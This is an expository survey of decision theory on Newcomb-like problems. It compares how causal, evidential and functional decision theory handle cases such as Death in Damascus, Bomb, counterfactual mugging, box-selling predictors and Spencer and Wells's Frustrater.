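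Schwarz has another objection to supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. An agent who supposes this presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false. Her credences then break the rule that anything entailed by a certainty is also certain, so they are no longer classical probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs, but Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherent probabilities. He also asks whether the function's outputs in other problems should stay fixed. If they may change, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

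Demski denies that Bomb needs such suppositions. We can draw Bomb as a tree of chance events, observations and choices, like a one-player game, and calculate the value of each plan from the stated probabilities. This answers the objection about coherence as it applies to updateless choice in such problems, but FDT still needs the suppositions to deal with copies.

Schwarz finds it odd that FDT recommends refusing a blackmailer because of situations in which nobody refuses. The tree makes sense of this too, since a person can follow the plan "refuse if blackmailed" all her life without ever meeting a blackmailer.

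### What a translation between problems preserves

A recent proposal in an online forum offers a formal way to describe decision problems that the different theories can share. A problem consists of complete possible histories, the agent's possible policies, a utility for each history, and, for each policy, a probability distribution over the histories that fit it. These distributions contain the policy mapping as well as what the agent observes along the way.

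To translate such a problem into one for CDT, we must add the agent's credences about which policy she actually follows and a rule for what would happen if she followed another. The translation preserves the histories, the utilities and the probabilities conditional on the policy she actually follows. These do not determine what would happen if a one-boxer took both boxes. CDT gets its answer from the added rule, under which the million would still be in its box.

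The translation into a problem for EDT also requires the agent's credences about her own policy and the order in which she observes and chooses. Once she has observed something, EDT evaluates her options using only the histories in which she makes that observation, so the prior probability of that observation no longer affects the evaluation.

The proposal includes a condition under which EDT's advice stays the same after the observation and agrees with the best plan. The condition is that any history that fits two policies has the same probability under both. CDT's advice also stays the same under this condition, provided that its added rule makes the outcome depend only on the policy we suppose, not on the one the agent actually follows. The condition holds when no history fits two different policies, as in the first two rows below.

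| Problem | A history that fits both policies | Its probability under each |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a future toss | None | |
| Newcomb's problem | None | |
| Transparent boxes | The second box is empty and she takes the $1,000 | 0.1 if she would leave the $1,000 beside a million, 0.9 if she would take it |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin lands heads and she receives $10,000 | 0.5 if she would pay after tails, 0 if she would refuse |
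| Termite letter | She has no termites and gets no letter | 0 if she would pay, 0.9 if she would refuse |
| Bomb | There is no bomb and she takes Left | Almost 1 if she would take Left beside a bomb, 10^−24 if she would take Right |

The bet and the mugging offer the same lotteries over money, but in the mugging, unlike the bet, the agent's response to one observation changes the probability of a history in which she never makes that observation. A mapping from policies to lotteries over money omits this difference. UDT can choose a plan without that information, but the recommendations of EDT and CDT depend on what the agent has observed.

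The error rate in Bomb also matters for a formal reason. If the predictor were infallible, someone who planned to take Left would never see a bomb. Her plan and the plan to take Right on seeing a bomb would have her act the same way in every situation she could reach, yet the two plans would have different prospects. She could not use EDT to decide what to do on seeing a bomb, because she would have given that observation zero probability. The proposal's author thinks that an agent who sees something she considered impossible should conclude that she faces a different problem.

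## Predictors who punish whichever option you choose

The causal mapping can change with the agent's opinion of what she will do. This didn't matter in the diligence exam or Newcomb's problem, where the same act looked better whatever she expected to do. But a hostile predictor can arrange the payoffs so that whichever option she expects to take looks worse than another.

The best-known example is a story in Gibbard and Harper (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book lists the city he will be in.

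In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) add dollar values to the problem. The agent values her life at $1,000, and traveling to Aleppo costs $1. Death predicted yesterday where she would go, and he is never wrong.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

She will die wherever she goes, so on the evidential mapping staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1. EDT recommends staying because that saves the dollar.

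Her choice has no influence on Death, so CDT uses her present credence about where he is. Since he never errs, her credence that he is in a given city equals her credence that she will be there. If her credence that she will stay is s, staying is worth 1,000(1 − s), and fleeing is worth 999s − (1 − s) = 1,000s − 1.

| Credence that she will stay | Causal value of staying | Causal value of fleeing | Evidential values |
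|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 989 | 0 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 | 0 and −1 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 | 0 and −1 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 99 | 0 and −1 |

As she leans towards one city, the other looks better. Neither city is ratifiable, meaning that neither has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that she takes it. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, calls a decision problem unstable if no option is best both by the agent's present credences and on the supposition that she takes it.

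The evidential values stay fixed only while the agent learns nothing about herself that weakens the link between her choice and Death's. Khan examines an evidential theorist who does learn such things as she deliberates, as the tickle defence supposes. Suppose her probability that Death is in Aleppo starts at 0 if she stays and 1 if she flees, and both move to 0.5 at the same rate. Staying is then worth 500 and fleeing 499, and staying is worth a dollar more throughout. If the two probabilities met near 0 instead, she would flee.

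### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Plommer (2015) reports in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Gibbard and Harper considered the instability an oddity of such cases, not of CDT. Plommer replies that this is little help to anyone who has to decide where to go.

Later causal theorists, drawing on work by Brian Skyrms, treat the first calculation as the start of deliberation. Suppose the agent begins 90 per cent confident that she will stay. Fleeing is then worth 899 and staying 100. Since she thinks of herself as someone who follows CDT, this result is evidence that she will flee. She becomes less confident that she will stay, which raises her credence that Death is in Aleppo, and she repeats the calculation with her new credences until her credence in staying reaches 0.5005. At that point the two acts have equal value, so the calculation gives her no reason to change her mind again.

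James Joyce holds that she may do either at this point, or toss a coin. Her earlier preference for fleeing doesn't count, because it ignored information that was freely available to her. Frank Arntzenius also has her deliberate until she reaches an equilibrium, but Soares and Levinstein read him as holding that CDT then settles only what she should believe about her choice, not what she should do.

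This method gives a fairly attractive answer to a case by Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. In Plommer's version, living without them is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −100, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't. Pressing has a causal value of about 4.5 if he is nearly sure that he won't press, and about −94.5 if he is nearly sure that he will. He reaches equilibrium when he thinks there is a 1 in 22 chance that he will press, so he expects not to press.

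Plommer mainly argues against the idea that the agent can avoid regret by making a mixed decision, which assigns a probability to each act and leaves the choice to chance. Suppose she decides to stay with probability 0.5005. If Death foresees only this probability and picks his own city at random, she has roughly an even chance of surviving, and neither city looks better. But if he foresees where she will end up, she always dies, and the mixed decision is worth about −$0.50. Choosing either city outright still has a causal value of 499.5, so she regrets the mixed decision as soon as she makes it.

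Arntzenius calculated the value of a mixed decision by averaging the values of its acts. Plommer shows why this is a mistake using two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But someone who agrees to bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, is certain to lose $100. Plommer still tentatively accepts Joyce's proposal, which doesn't rely on this averaging but keeps the equilibrium as the right state of belief in which to choose.

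### A coin and a mountain

Soares and Levinstein use a case of Ahmed's to show what is still wrong at the equilibrium. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a $1 coin that will randomly determine which city she goes to. Death can predict whether she buys the coin but not how it will land. She will die if she doesn't buy it, while buying it gives her an even chance of surviving, for an expected value of $499 after the price of the coin.

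CDT tells her not to buy. The causal values of the two cities add up to 1,000, so one of them is always worth at least 500. The coin only sends her to one of the cities she could have walked to for free, and it doesn't change where Death is. Causal theorists usually reason this way about things an agent can't influence, but here the reasoning leaves her certain to die, when paying a dollar would have given her an even chance of surviving.

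Another of their cases, Death on Olympus, adds a third destination. Climbing the mountain costs $1,001, but anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Either city beats the mountain in every column, so deliberation under CDT can never end in climbing. Yet Death will be wherever she goes, so she receives 500 on the mountain and nothing in a city. EDT therefore recommends climbing. FDT does too, because Death in effect runs her decision function to make his forecast, so both of them would go to whichever destination it output.

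Soares and Levinstein think these verdicts are much clearer than any verdict about Newcomb's problem, and they base their argument for FDT on them. CDT fails here, and EDT fails with the termite letter, where it recommends paying $1,000 for good news. FDT recommends buying the coin, climbing the mountain and refusing to pay for the letter. Anyone who accepts FDT on these grounds also has to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The published version, Levinstein and Soares (2020), keeps the claim that the best act can be causally dominated.

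Cases where the punishment comes from a common cause are harder for FDT. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, an agent has a gun pointed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of people have a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes them miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, while only one in ten people without it do. Based on the population figures, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so the expected value given that she shoots is about −16.7. CDT is unstable here too, and EDT recommends not shooting.

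Soares and Levinstein say that FDT gives no answer until we know how the lesion works. In the version they develop, the lesion sometimes makes people shoot or abstain automatically, and otherwise leaves the decision to their FDT reasoning. The automatic cases don't affect FDT's recommendation, since its output makes no difference to them, and in the rest it recommends shooting. They concede that people who shoot may still do worse on average, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem explain their smaller winnings in much the same way. FDT's defenders can answer that the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, doesn't respond to what the function would return, but someone drawn to FDT because it avoids predictable losses may find that answer disappointing.

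### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death with a seller who wants to make a profit. She offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot choose at random.

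Whichever box he buys has a 0.25 chance of containing $3. He therefore receives $0.75 on average for his dollar, for an average loss of $0.25, so according to EDT he should buy nothing.

Under CDT he should buy a box, and the proof uses only his credences about the prediction. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted he would buy the first box, and p₂ his credence that she predicted the second. The first box is full with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. She can't have predicted both, so p₁ + p₂ is at most 1, and at least one of the two credences is at most 0.5. That box has at least an even chance of holding $3, so its expected value is at least $1.50. On the causal mapping, buying it brings an expected gain of at least $0.50.

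Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Deliberating beforehand doesn't stop him from buying, because even if he comes to think he is equally likely to buy either box, he still values each at more than a dollar and buying nothing at zero.

The seller can manage with much less accuracy. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The buyer still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, although the box he takes will hold less than 95 cents on average. He would be safe only if he were completely unpredictable, which a deterministic program can't be if the seller has read its code. If he has a coin, the seller can watch for a toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Under CDT, he should then not toss the coin, because tossing it would cause the boxes to be empty.

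Ratifiability doesn't help him either. If he is confident that he will buy one of the boxes, the other looks better. If he is confident that he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one.

In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money, not just to lose it on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays, although turning down both offers would have cost him nothing. An evidential theorist who knew on Monday that he would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

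Causal theorists already accept that their advice about Newcomb's problem changes once the predictor has examined the agent, because the agent then loses her influence over the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. His view changes only because Tuesday's choice is now the one he is making.

They consider two repairs. The first is to follow on Tuesday whatever plan one would have committed to on Monday. This avoids paying the $0.20, but it doesn't help a buyer who meets the seller only once. It also makes trivial earlier choices matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and a predictor examines her on Friday. On Saturday she would take one box, because she would have committed to that on Thursday.

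The second repair drops the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each box. He could keep a range of credences, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is, and judge each option by the worst of them. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better on every credence. However, this rule is very cautious. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", which fits their argument as long as the buyer must have precise credences and cannot hide his choice.

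### The envelope with $40

One can reject orthodox CDT because of cases like these and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Spencer and Wells do in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. In their main example, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor called the Frustrater has put a total of $100 in the boxes. If he expected her to take one box, he put all the money in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

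The causal values of the boxes add up to $100 whatever she believes, so at least one is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope. But if the Frustrater is right nine times in ten, a box brings her at most $10 on average. Spencer and Wells think she should clearly take the $40 in the envelope. They describe a commuter in a similar position, who can take a ferry or one of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower. Because commuters think alike, the highway she picks is probably the slow one.

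Another case challenges the dominance principle. One of two boxes holds $100, and she receives the contents of the box whose button she presses. She also gets $5 if she uses her right hand. The predictor again tries to leave her with the empty box, but he has scanned only half of her brain. He correctly predicts 90 per cent of right-handed presses and 50 per cent of left-handed ones. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. Yet people who use their right hand average $15, and people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, and that a rational agent may therefore choose an act that another act causally dominates.

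One-boxers also do better on average, so Spencer and Wells have to explain why this argument doesn't support one-boxing. Part of their answer is Wells's defence from unequal opportunities. That defence doesn't help people who use their right hand, because everyone in this case has the same $105 available, including the bonus.

They also argue that a value can guide an agent's choice only if she can know of some option that it has the most of that value, and could still know this on the supposition that she takes it. In Newcomb's problem, she knows that the two boxes together contain more money than the opaque box alone, and she still knows this if she supposes that she takes both, so she should take both. With the Frustrater, any box that looks best stops looking best once she supposes that she takes it, so causal expected utility can't guide her.

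This is stricter than preferring ratifiable options. In an example from Skyrms, an agent chooses among three shells. If the predictor expected her to take the first, it holds $1 and the others are empty. If he expected her to take the second or third, the shell he expected holds $9, the other of those two holds $10, and the first is empty. Only the first shell is ratifiable, but taking it for that reason yields about $1 when she could have had about $9. Spencer and Wells say she should take the first shell only if she is already highly confident that she will.

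A one-boxer can resist Spencer and Wells's argument by denying that choice aims at getting the most that the boxes actually offer, given what one cannot influence. Ahmed suggested that she could instead aim to maximize what an agent would expect to get if she knew every fact for which her choice is no evidence. Spencer and Wells find this implausible. If the Frustrater has in fact put $100 in box A, they say, there is a clear sense in which the agent ought to take box A, but on Ahmed's proposal she ought to take the envelope even in that sense. An evidential theorist may not share this intuition, because she thinks looking into the boxes would change the problem.

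Spencer's later paper implies that removing options can make a rational act irrational, which some will find hard to accept. Suppose we remove the second button from the case of the two hands. The agent can now press only one button, with either hand, and using her right hand dominates using her left. Spencer thinks she should now use her right hand, although pressing with her left was rational before. Yudkowsky faulted Abby for letting a poor extra option change her choice, and Spencer has to explain why such changes are acceptable here. He argues that no single quantity makes choices rational in every problem, and that the available options help determine which quantity can guide the agent.

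### When there is a causal mapping to compare

The mapping thesis compares problems by the agent's beliefs, but in an unstable problem the beliefs that CDT relies on change as the agent deliberates. Suppose two people meet Death, face the same payoffs, and are both certain that he is never wrong. One is 90 per cent confident that she will stay, and the other is 90 per cent confident that she will flee. Their evidential mappings are identical. On the causal mapping, fleeing is better by 799 for the first and staying is better by 801 for the second. If they act at once, CDT gives them opposite advice without violating the causal reading of the thesis. If they first deliberate to the equilibrium, both arrive at the same mapping, so on this version of CDT two problems may have no mapping to share until deliberation ends.

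Even then, two problems with the same causal mapping can differ in a way that seems to matter. Suppose travel is free again, and compare Death the predictor with a Death who tossed a fair coin yesterday to choose his city. At the equilibrium, each city is worth 500 in both problems, and buying the stranger's $1 coin is worth 499. The causal mappings are the same, so the causal reading requires the same choices, and CDT recommends that the agent keep her dollar in both. This is good advice against the Death who tossed a coin, because she already has an even chance of surviving, but against the predictor she loses that chance by not buying the coin.

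Spencer and Wells avoid this kind of result by giving up both readings of the thesis. In the case of the two hands, if a fair coin had determined where the $100 went, the causal mapping would be the same as for an agent who is evenly split between the buttons, but their rule would require the right hand. Their rule also requires taking one box in the observer's game and both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have the same evidential mapping. To apply the rule, an agent has to know both her current causal mapping and how it would change on the supposition that she takes each option.
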